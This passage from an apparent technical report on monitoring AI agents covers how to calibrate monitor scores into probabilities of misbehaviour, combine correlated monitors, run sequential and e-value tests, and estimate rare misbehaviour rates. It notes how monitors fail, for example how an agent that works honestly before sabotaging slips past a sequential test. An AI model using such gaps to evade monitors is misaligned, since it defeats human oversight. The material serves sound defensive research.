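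Other tests found similar jumps in false alarms. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on one collection of benign prompts gave rates of 27% and 31% on another. Setting the threshold on half of the second collection's 250 benign prompts gave a rate of about 5% on the other half. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 79% against a 5% target. Resetting the threshold on benign examples from the new setting corrected this too.

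*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a limit on the remaining error. If a developer sets the threshold on m independent benign examples, then with 95% confidence the false positive rate exceeds its target by no more than

√(log(2 / 0.05) / (2m)).

With 1,000 examples the limit is 4.3 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million examples. The rule of three needs far fewer at low rates, since 3,000 benign examples with no false flags support a false-flag rate of 0.1% or less. Neither result bounds the miss rate, so local benign data can correct the denominator of the ratio but not the numerator.

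### Correcting for a new base rate

If label shift does hold, a developer can estimate the new base rate without any new labels. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this with expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the unknown labels and estimating the base rate. In terms of likelihood ratios, the steps are:

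1. Start with a guess for π, usually the base rate in the training data.
2. For each new action i with ratio rᵢ, compute its probability of misbehaviour, pᵢ = π rᵢ / (π rᵢ + 1 − π).
3. Replace π with the average of all the pᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

Suppose a monitor gives a high score to 60% of misbehaviour and 1% of benign conduct, a middle score to 30% and 9%, and a low score to 10% and 90%. A new deployment produces 10,000 actions, of which 100 are misbehaviour, though the developer doesn't know this. Starting from π = 50%, the first iteration is:

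| Score | Actions | Ratio | Probability of misbehaviour | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 159 | 60 | 98.4% | 156 |
| Middle | 921 | 3.3 | 76.9% | 708 |
| Low | 8,920 | 0.11 | 10.0% | 892 |

The expected cases add up to 1,757, so the new estimate of π is 17.6%. The next three iterations give 7.4%, 4.0% and 2.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at the correct 1%.

The algorithm fails if benign conduct changes. Suppose benign actions in the new deployment get the high score 2% of the time instead of 1%, and the low score 89% of the time instead of 90%. The estimate then settles at 2.6%, because the algorithm can fit the extra high scores only by raising its estimate of misbehaviour. With no misbehaviour, it would settle at 1.6%. If the true base rate were 1 in 10,000, this small change would make the estimate about 160 times too high.

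Saerens and colleagues also assume that the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate and that the new dataset is large enough. In one of their tests, on artificial data with a true base rate of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true base rate. Accuracy fell slightly when they corrected for a change that hadn't happened, so they recommend running a statistical test for a change first. The lowest base rate they tried was 10%, and an error of 4.7 percentage points would be very large relative to the base rate of rare misbehaviour.

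*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives a stricter version of the first assumption, stating that EM converges to the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. A developer therefore can't rely on EM to repair a monitor whose ratios are wrong.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested the correction on Jev, the commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. They resampled five labelled text datasets so that only the class frequencies changed, which ensured that label shift held. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so they used its average output on unlabelled examples in place of a training base rate. EM still helped only modestly. It reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where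 Jev was worst calibrated, and had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much more.

### Good ranking without calibration in RLCDAlignBench

In RLCDAlignBench (September 2026), the collection Guo and colleagues built to test Jev, the task changes too. Its 44 benchmarks cover ten types of failure and contain 7,193 labelled outputs from five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues asked Jev one general question about each output, such as whether the response was sycophantic, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They could evaluate this approach on 31 of the 44 benchmarks.

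Jev ranked outputs well without training on these benchmarks. Its median area under the ROC curve was 0.886, and it beat simple classifiers based on text length or word patterns on 25 of the 31 benchmarks. Its probabilities also looked well calibrated when Guo and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 0.047. But the median error across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of about 0.074 by chance, because the benchmarks are small.

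Pooling hides overestimates and underestimates because they cancel out. In a closely related pool of Jev's answers, the average probability was 34% and the actual failure rate was 36%. But for social bias, the average probability was 35% and the failure rate was about 90%. Across individual sets of outputs, the average probability typically differed from the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

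EM made the flags worse, even though this looks like the kind of error it should correct. Guo and colleagues scored the flags with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of failures that the monitor flags.

| Method | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.568 |
| Jev with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.706 |
| EM, starting from a base rate of 50% | 0.571 |
| EM, starting from Jev's average output of 34% | 0.690 |
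| Threshold fitted on 10 labelled outputs | 0.793 |
| Threshold fitted on half of the outputs | 0.822 |
| Best possible threshold | 0.849 |

One likely reason is that Jev's probabilities were too close to the middle, with a calibration slope of 1.58 within a typical set of outputs. Adjusting for a new base rate can't correct the slope because it adds the same constant to every log odds.

Ten labels worked better because fitting a threshold requires only a good ranking and one number set locally. Fitting a threshold on ten labels raised median F1 from 0.535 to 0.829 on four benchmarks labelled by unvalidated fixed rules, but it typically lowered F1 by 0.025 on the eight benchmarks with validated labels.

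A monitor can still rank cases well on a new task when its probabilities no longer hold. Correcting the threshold for that task doesn't calibrate the likelihood ratios. A developer who knows only that scores above 0.35 are worth flagging can't tell whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20 or 2,000.

Failures are also much more common in the benchmarks than in rare-event settings. The 38 benchmarks with enough failures and successes to analyse had failure rates from 4% to 94%, so ten random outputs usually included both. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, ten random actions have a 99.9% chance of containing no misbehaviour.

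### How many local labels are needed

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared two ways of recalibrating a language model that rates answers from 1 to 5. One fits a straight line from the judge's scores to reference scores, and the other trains a small neural network that can fit a curve. Each method used either 100 or 1,500 anchors, which are answers with both a judge's score and a reference score. Morandi then tested them on 200 other answers:

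| Method | Anchors | Average error in points | Mismatch with the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected and reference scores, where lower is better. Adding 1,400 anchors did not improve the straight-line correction, and Morandi estimates that it stops improving after about 30 to 50. Fifty repetitions with new random data confirmed this. The neural network kept improving, but Morandi ran it only once for each number of anchors. Morandi also simulated the judge's bias and included a curve that no straight line can fit, which gave the network part of its advantage. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not from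 people.

For monitors, the finding supports starting with logistic calibration, which also fits a line. But 100 anchors give a much more precise fit on a quality scale, where every answer gives information about the slope, than with rare misbehaviour, where the number of positives limits precision. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to label about 500,000 random actions to find 50 positives.

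A more practical plan is to re-estimate the false positive rate locally and keep the true positive rate from the original calibration. In the example with half editing and half administrative work, 10,000 local benign actions would produce about 210 false flags, enough to estimate their rate to within about 14%. The developer still has to assume that misbehaviour is as easy to detect as before, and should use any local examples of misbehaviour to check that assumption. Even ten would reveal a fall in detection from 80% to 20%.

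Partial pooling can help when there are few labels. Morandi describes a version of the linear method that treats the slopes and intercepts for different rating criteria as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for a criterion with five anchors also use data from the other criteria. A monitor's developer could do the same across kinds of task. Morandi tested only one criterion, so there is no measurement of how much pooling would help.

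Anchors must also represent the traffic the correction will apply to. Morandi warns that taking too many anchors from one end of the score range biases the fitted slope. A developer who labels mainly high-scoring actions should therefore weight each labelled action by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### Model updates

An update to the agent can change both distributions in the ratio, because the new model may do ordinary work differently and misbehave in different ways. The security company Sophos gives an example of a change in ordinary work. One of its detection rules, more than five years old, looks for a text formatting style that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. AI agents now write ordinary commands in a similar style and trigger the rule.

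The monitor's scores can also depend on which model wrote the text. Guo and colleagues compared Jev's flags with human judgements of harmful compliance, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.874 on one model's responses but 0.668 on GPT-3.5's, and the best possible threshold for GPT-3.5 raised it only to 0.688. If the agent is updated, changing the threshold may therefore not be enough.

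Updating the monitor changes what its scores mean, even if the agent stays the same. When only the monitor has changed, the developer can recalibrate by running the new version on the old labelled transcripts, without collecting new labels. Fixing the monitor's version prevents surprise updates, though a commercial provider may eventually withdraw that version. Scores can also vary without an update. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same 500 examples from each dataset to one version of Jev four times. Its decisions agreed on at least 96% of the examples, but individual probabilities differed by up to 0.29.

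Probes are affected on both sides because they read the agent's activations. *D²-Monitor* (2026) notes that developers fit a probe once, while the model's weights and safety policy may change later. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* measured how much worse probes perform when moved between models, using 30 pairs. With thresholds reset to give 5% false alarms, the best transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes trained on the target model. Transferred logistic probes caught 51%, and another method caught 6%. A flag's likelihood ratio therefore ranged from 1.2 to about 17 at the same false alarm rate.

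A developer can watch for unannounced changes by comparing recent scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and sets the alarm threshold by simulation. Its automatic correction after an alarm often failed, so collecting new labels is a better response. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, misbehaviour is too small a share of traffic to noticeably shift the overall score distribution. An alarm therefore almost always means that benign conduct or the monitor has changed. If an agent were updated and its misbehaviour became harder to detect, that change would not trigger an alarm.

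## Combining many actions and several monitors

One action rarely produces a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome a low base rate. Developers can combine evidence from several monitors of the same action, or from many actions by the same agent, but multiplying the individual ratios often gives the wrong combined ratio.

### When to multiply ratios

For two scores s₁ and s₂, the rules of probability give

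P(s₁, s₂ | M) / P(s₁, s₂ | B) = P(s₁ | M) / P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | M, s₁) / P(s₂ | B, s₁).

The last factor is the ratio for s₂ among actions that received s₁. It equals the ordinary ratio for s₂ if the scores are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an action is benign or misbehaviour, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose two monitors each flag 80% of misbehaviour and 0.8% of benign actions, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the monitors always agree, the ratio for two flags is still 100, but multiplying their separate ratios gives 10,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this error raises the estimated probability of misbehaviour from about 1% to about 50%.

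Most pairs of monitors agree only some of the time. The next table assumes that they miss misbehaviour independently, so both flag 64% of it, and varies the correlation between their false flags:

| Correlation between false flags | Benign actions that both flag | Ratio of two flags | Probability of misbehaviour at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.014% | 4,500 | 31% |
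| 0.05 | 0.046% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 0.39 | 0.32% | 200 | 2% |

A correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, cuts the ratio sevenfold. Independent monitors would almost never flag the same benign action, so even a small correlation accounts for most of the cases where both do.

A developer can measure that overlap on benign traffic alone. If each monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour, the share that both catch must be between 60% and 80%, however their misses are related. Dividing those limits by the measured rate of joint false flags gives the likelihood ratio for a joint flag to within a factor of 1.33. This requires no examples of misbehaviour that both monitors have scored.

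### Correlated errors among language-model judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven model families. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

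k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With φ at 0.39, no number of judges could provide more evidence than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence predicts. Unanimity therefore justified odds of about 10 to 1, but multiplying as if the votes were independent would have suggested 10,000 to 1. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Some questions are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the gap.

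Other tests also found that models make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing dissimilar models for an ensemble reduced wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), but by no more than 4.3 per 100 questions.

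The ratio depends on how correlated the monitors' false flags are on benign agent actions, and none of these figures measures that. Overall agreement between monitors is a poor substitute, because good monitors also agree on real misbehaviour. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) compares 24 monitors and finds that agreement rises with skill and that much of the apparent diversity among weak monitors is noise.

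### Fitting one ratio to several scores

When monitors give scores instead of flags, the usual repair is logistic fusion, which extends logistic calibration to several scores. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* uses it to merge different systems' scores into one ratio. For two monitors the formula is

log r = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂.

The developer fits all three numbers together on labelled actions that both monitors have scored. If the monitors largely duplicate each other, the fit gives each a smaller weight.

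Suppose each monitor's scores follow the two normal distributions in the earlier example, and the two monitors' scores have correlation ρ within each class. The correct fused log ratio is then the sum of the two separate log ratios divided by 1 + ρ. Two scores of 4, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 on its own, have a combined ratio of 3.3 million when ρ is 0, about 22,000 when it is 0.5, and 1,800 when it is 1. For k equally good monitors, the divisor is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, as in Kohli's formula.

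The number of positives needed depends on whether the monitors agree. If ρ is 0.5, benign data is unlimited and the scores are normally distributed, ten positives are enough to estimate the ratio for two scores of 4 to within a factor of about 1.4 (one standard error). If one monitor returns 5 and the other 1, the error with ten positives is a factor of 3.5, and reducing it to 1.5 requires about 100 positives. Barlow and colleagues found that 20 or 30 positives were sometimes too few to calibrate even one score. A developer with fewer than about 100 positives could calibrate each monitor separately, measure ρ on benign traffic, and divide the summed log ratios by 1 + ρ. This assumes that the correlation is the same for misbehaviour.

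Fusion can still overstate the highest ratios. If both monitors give extreme scores to the same authorised security drills, a correlation estimated mostly from ordinary work won't reflect that overlap.

### Wald's sequential test

An agent's session produces a sequence of observations, and a developer would like to stop a misbehaving agent early. Abraham Wald designed a test for this kind of problem in the 1940s. It multiplies the likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops when the product crosses one of two thresholds. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) applies the same test to ratios learned from data.

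If a is the acceptable false alarm rate and b the acceptable miss rate, the thresholds are approximately

(1 − b) / a for an alarm and b / (1 − a) for clearing the session.

An alarm threshold of (1 − b)/a means that every sequence ending in an alarm is at least that many times as probable under misbehaviour as under benign conduct. The probability of an alarm under misbehaviour is at most 1, so the probability under benign conduct is at most a/(1 − b), which is close to a when b is small.

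Suppose a monitor flags 20% of a misbehaving agent's actions and 1% of a benign agent's, independently from one action to the next. A flag multiplies the running ratio by 20, and an unflagged action multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.99, or 0.81. With a at 0.1% and b at 10%, the thresholds are 900 and 0.1. One run might be:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
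| Running ratio | 0.81 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 211 | 171 | 3,411 |

The test raises an alarm at the seventh action. If one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, the probability that this one does is 25%. The test would clear a session with no flags after 11 actions.

The lower threshold is dangerous for agents. The test assumes that a misbehaving agent misbehaves from the start, so an agent that works honestly for 11 actions and then sabotages something would escape. Removing the lower threshold isn't enough, because after 100 unflagged actions the running ratio is below one in a billion, too low for several later flags to raise it back up. A better method is to keep a separate running ratio for each point where misbehaviour could start and average them with weights fixed in advance. With 100 equally weighted starting points, the average is at least a hundredth of the ratio for the true starting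 point.

### How errors grow over a long session

Multiplication also compounds calibration errors. If every ratio is 5% too high, the product is 130 times too high after 100 actions and 17,000 times too high after 200. An error too small to notice on one action can therefore decide the outcome of a long session. Dependence between actions can also inflate the product, since a benign agent that restarts servers all afternoon may trigger the same false flag repeatedly.

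A developer can avoid multiplying likelihood ratios across actions by treating the session so far as a single observation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate classifier for each step on all the scores up to that step, then divides the classifier's odds by the training odds, as for a single action. This captures dependence between steps, but the classifier has more inputs to fit with the same number of labelled sessions.

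### E-values and Ville's inequality

A score can control false alarms without being a correct likelihood ratio, as long as it is an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose average under benign conduct is at most 1. A calibrated likelihood ratio is an e-value because its benign average is exactly 1. So is any ratio with the correct benign probability in the denominator, even if the numerator is a guess, because the probabilities in the numerator still add up to 1. A bad guess about misbehaviour makes the test less likely to detect it but causes no extra false alarms, which suits developers who have few examples of misbehaviour.

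Now multiply such numbers over a session, where each factor averages at most 1 given everything that came before it. Ville's inequality states that

P(the product ever reaches 1/a | B) ≤ a.

If we stop every benign session when its product first reaches 1/a, the average product at the stopping point is still at most 1. The share of sessions that reach 1/a therefore can't exceed a, for the same reason that few benign actions can have large ratios. With a threshold of 1,000, at most one benign session in 1,000 ever triggers an alarm, however long it lasts and however often the developer checks.

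Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) point out in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other. Averaging the two monitors' ratios of 100 gives 100, which is correct if the monitors always agree but far too cautious if they are independent.

The developer must know an upper limit on the false positive rate at each step, given the session so far. Knowing that the overall rate is 1% is not enough. If the true rate is 1.1%, the factors of 20 and 0.81 average 1.019 over benign actions, and the average product grows to about 13,000 over 500 actions. In sessions of administrative work, the rate might be 4%. Using 4% as the limit reduces the factor for a flag from 20 to 5, and the seven-action run above would end at 60 instead of 3,411.

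The limit is calculated from data and could be wrong. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, account for this in a question-answering system, where a "miss" is a set of answers that omits the right one. They calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from fresh labelled questions. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most *a* plus the chance that a limit is wrong, even if the operator changes the model along the way. With this total set to 5%, their alarm went off in all 210 replays with a harmful change and in none of the 222 without one. Each new version of the system needed new calibration data, which for a monitor would mean new benign sessions.

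Using estimated ratios can break the guarantee on false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues used a variant of Ville's threshold to detect when agents answering questions and solving maths problems were heading for a wrong answer. It exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. They instead recorded the highest running ratio that each successful run in a calibration set reached, and set the threshold near the top of those values. On one dataset, with a permitted rate of 40%, this threshold had a false alarm rate of 31% and caught 78% of failures, while the Ville variant had a rate of 41% and caught 84%.

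The repair works even when the likelihood ratios are wrong, as long as new benign sessions resemble the old ones. Sadhuka and colleagues needed only a few hundred labelled runs, but they allowed many false alarms. Under their formula, limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 benign sessions, which matches the rule of three.

### Searching through millions of actions

A developer who searches a large collection of actions for the most suspicious one will always find one that looks suspicious, even if all of them are benign. A p-value is the probability that benign conduct would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. If a score has a p-value of 1 in a million, ten million benign actions will produce about ten scores at least that high.

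Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local p-value, calculated as if the place of the signal were known in advance, from the global one, which is the chance of a result that strong anywhere in the search. For N independent tests with a smallest p-value of p,

global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and Np is an upper limit whether or not the tests are independent. For a global p-value of 5% across ten million actions, one action needs a local p-value of about 5 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that a score is that rare takes about 600 million benign actions.

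Np is too strict when tests overlap. The ATLAS experiment searched for the Higgs boson over a wide range of masses, but neighbouring masses share much of the same data. Correcting for the search raised the p-value from 1.7 in a billion (local) to 1.7 in ten million (global), a factor of only about 100. A developer's tests also overlap when they try several prompts or overlapping time windows. Physicists often measure the correction by running the entire search on simulated data without a signal, and developers could run theirs on batches of benign traffic.

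Grosso and colleagues insist that anyone who reports a global p-value should say what counted as "elsewhere". It could be one session, one customer or everything the company monitored that year, and each choice gives a different p-value.

If you apply Bayes' rule with a base rate per action, you don't need to correct further for the number of actions checked, because the low prior odds already account for it. Judging whether a collection of N actions contains any misbehaviour requires a likelihood ratio for the whole collection. If at most one of the actions is bad and each is equally likely to be the one, this ratio is the average of the N individual ratios. Among ten million actions, a single ratio of one million adds only 0.1 to that average.

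A developer choosing actions for review can tolerate some false leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of N actions from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and selects the first k actions. If the tests are independent, at most a fraction q of the selected actions will be false leads on average. With a million actions and q at one half, a developer could select 40 actions if the 40th smallest p-value were 2 in 100,000 or less. Grosso and colleagues recommend this kind of rule for screening and a stricter one for announcing a discovery.

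### Higher criticism

Sometimes no single action stands out, but too many are slightly suspicious. The statistician John Tukey told a story about a researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is too large to be due to chance, and called this higher criticism.

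Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea to every significance level t. If F(t) is the fraction of N p-values that are at most t, their statistic is the largest value of

√N × (F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t)),

which is the excess of small p-values in standard deviations. In practice they recommend leaving out p-values below 1/N, which make the statistic erratic. In their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), this version exceeds 4 in about 1% of datasets without a signal.

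One of their simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 have a mean of 2 and the rest a mean of 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. If these were monitor scores, about 233 benign actions would score above 3.5, along with 67 cases of misbehaviour. The total would be 4.4 standard deviations above the count expected from benign actions alone, so the developer could be fairly sure that something was wrong. But a reviewer who opened all 300 would find that 78% were benign, and would miss the other 933 cases of misbehaviour because they scored below 3.5.

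Donoho and Jin describe exactly when this happens as N grows. Write the base rate as π = N^(−γ) and the gap between the two means as √(2h log N), so that a larger γ means rarer misbehaviour and a larger h means more obvious misbehaviour. No test can detect that misbehaviour is present if h is below the detection boundary:

- h = γ − ½, for γ between ½ and ¾
- h = (1 − √(1 − γ))², for γ between ¾ and 1.

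Above it, higher criticism succeeds without knowing γ or h. The Neyman–Pearson ratio test needs both. Finding most of the individual cases requires h to exceed γ. For a million actions, the formulas give these gaps, in standard deviations:

| Base rate | Gap needed to detect that misbehaviour is present | Gap needed to find most cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | close to 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
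| 1 in 100,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Between the two gaps, a developer can learn that some agents are misbehaving without being able to say which actions are responsible.

These are limits for very large N, and a million actions are not always enough. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a gap of 2.1, the excess is about 0.6 standard deviations at any threshold. At a gap of 3, as in the example with two normal distributions, the excess is about 4 standard deviations, which is barely detectable. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed near the boundary can be enormous.

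For very rare misbehaviour, higher criticism also has little advantage over checking whether the single highest score is too high. The two methods have the same boundary when γ is ¾ or more, and when misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 actions, the highest-score check needs a gap of 2.2, compared with 2.1 for higher criticism. Higher criticism is more useful for subtle misbehaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 actions.

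Both methods need accurate p-values, which require an accurate distribution of benign scores. In the simulation, if benign actions scored above 3.5 29% more often than expected, they would produce the same excess with no misbehaviour. A modest change in the mix of tasks could cause that increase. Donoho and Jin's review uses a genetic study of leukaemia to show how much the result depends on the distribution used for data with no signal. The study's higher criticism score had a p-value of about 5 in 100,000 when they assumed normal distributions, but about 1 in 100 when they shuffled the real data to remove any signal.

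A developer can estimate the benign distribution from earlier traffic on the same tasks instead of assuming its shape. The test then detects only changes from that earlier period, so it would miss misbehaviour that was equally common in both periods.

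## Estimating how often misbehaviour occurs

Converting a likelihood ratio into a probability requires a base rate. Developers can try to estimate the base rate from the monitor's own output, but at rates near 1 in 10,000, a small error in the monitor's estimated false positive rate can be larger than the base rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A monitor's flag rate, a, combines correct flags and false ones. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

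a = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The hypothetical monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 10,089 actions per million when the base rate is 1 in 10,000. With the exact rates, the formula recovers that base rate. With slightly wrong ones, it fails:

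| False positive rate the developer uses | Estimated cases per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 0.98% | 3.2 |
| 1.00% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 1.02% | −1.2 |

An error of one-fiftieth in the false positive rate triples the estimate or makes it negative. The estimate is much less sensitive to the true positive rate, and using 80% instead of 90% changes it only from 1.0 to 1.1.

Even if the developer knows the flag rate exactly, they need about five million verified benign actions to reduce the standard error to half the base rate. They would need only about 50,000 if the monitor's false positive rate were 1 in 10,000.

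It is hard to verify that the negatives are benign. If the developer treats all ordinary traffic as benign, the measured false positive rate equals the flag rate, so the estimated rate of misbehaviour is zero whatever the agents did. More generally, if a fraction ε of the negatives is hidden misbehaviour, the formula returns (π − ε) / (1 − ε), which is roughly the amount by which the true rate π exceeds ε. Anthropic counted its traffic as benign when it measured auto mode, so its false positive rate of 0.4% can't show how much of that traffic was misbehaviour.

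### Sampling and validation at Pinterest

Social media platforms face a similar problem with content that breaks their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system uses a language model to label a random sample of items, and from those labels it estimates the share of users' views that went to violating content.

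When violations make up 0.1% of views, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90% reports almost twice the real rate. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the figure by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They also put most of their validation effort into negatives, for a reason visible in the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

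[Var(a) + π² Var(TPR) + (1 − π)² Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)².

Because of the factor π², uncertainty about the true positive rate has almost no effect on the estimate. For the hypothetical monitor, measuring the true positive rate on 50 positives contributes an error of about 0.05 cases per 10,000 actions, compared with 11 from measuring the false positive rate on 10,000 negatives.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For misbehaviour at 1 in 10,000, that threshold would be a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor's false positive rate is below this threshold takes 300,000 verified benign actions with no false flags.

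To choose which items to label, Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to its views times a risk score from another model, then weights each label by the inverse of that probability. Risky items appear more often in the sample but count for less, so the estimate stays essentially unbiased. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

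The risk score doesn't have to be calibrated. In a simulation where about 0.5% of views were violations, making the score much less accurate widened the confidence interval by 63% but introduced no noticeable bias. Relying too heavily on the score is worse. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated the estimate.

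A developer of agents could use the same design with human reviewers in place of the labelling model. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged actions from traffic watched by the hypothetical monitor. About 45 of the flagged actions would be misbehaviour. Since 1.0089% of all actions are flagged, this gives an estimate of 0.9 caught cases per 10,000 actions, with a relative standard error of about 15%. The unflagged sample would probably contain no misbehaviour, which is compatible with up to 6 missed cases per 10,000. The developer would have a good estimate of the misbehaviour that the monitor catches, but only a loose upper limit on what it misses.

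### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the flag rate without estimating the two error rates. The developer needs a large set of actions with flags only, and a smaller random sample from the same traffic with both flags and true labels. The estimate is

π = (flag rate in the large set) − (flag rate in the labelled sample − true rate in the labelled sample).

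The bracketed term measures how much the monitor overcounts. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the true rate in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the two flag rates, with λ chosen to minimise the estimate's variance.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that grade other models' answers. They prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible in their setting. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labelled sample only to estimate error rates, ignoring the evidence about the base rate in the number of positives the sample contains.

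Their formulas give a less encouraging result when misbehaviour is rare. The table assumes the hypothetical monitor, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 labelled actions and unlimited flags. The last row uses the design in which reviewers choose which actions to read.

| Method | Standard error, in cases per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 11 |
| PPI | 10 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.0 |
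| Random labels, ignoring the monitor | 1.0 |
| Labels on 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged actions | 0.5 |

The labelled random sample contains about 100 false flags, and that number varies by about 10 from one sample to the next. PPI subtracts it in full, so the variation is much larger than the single real case that the sample contains on average. PPI++ avoids this by giving the flags a very small weight, λ. The best λ is 0.0089, which is the probability that a flag is real minus the tiny probability that an unflagged action is misbehaviour. At that weight, the monitor reduces the variance by less than 1%. It helps far more when developers use it to choose which actions people should read.

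A practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that a developer can reuse the error rates measured on one agent for the next, whereas PPI needs fresh labels from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this reuse is risky, because the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and a comparison using shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

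When misbehaviour is rare, reusing old error rates for a new agent can fail even if J is high. Suppose the new agent's benign work triggers the hypothetical monitor 1.1% of the time instead of 1.0%. The old error rates then give an estimate of 12 cases per 10,000 instead of 1, so a developer could mistake a slight change in working style for a twelvefold increase in misbehaviour.

### Estimating the base rate from likelihood ratios

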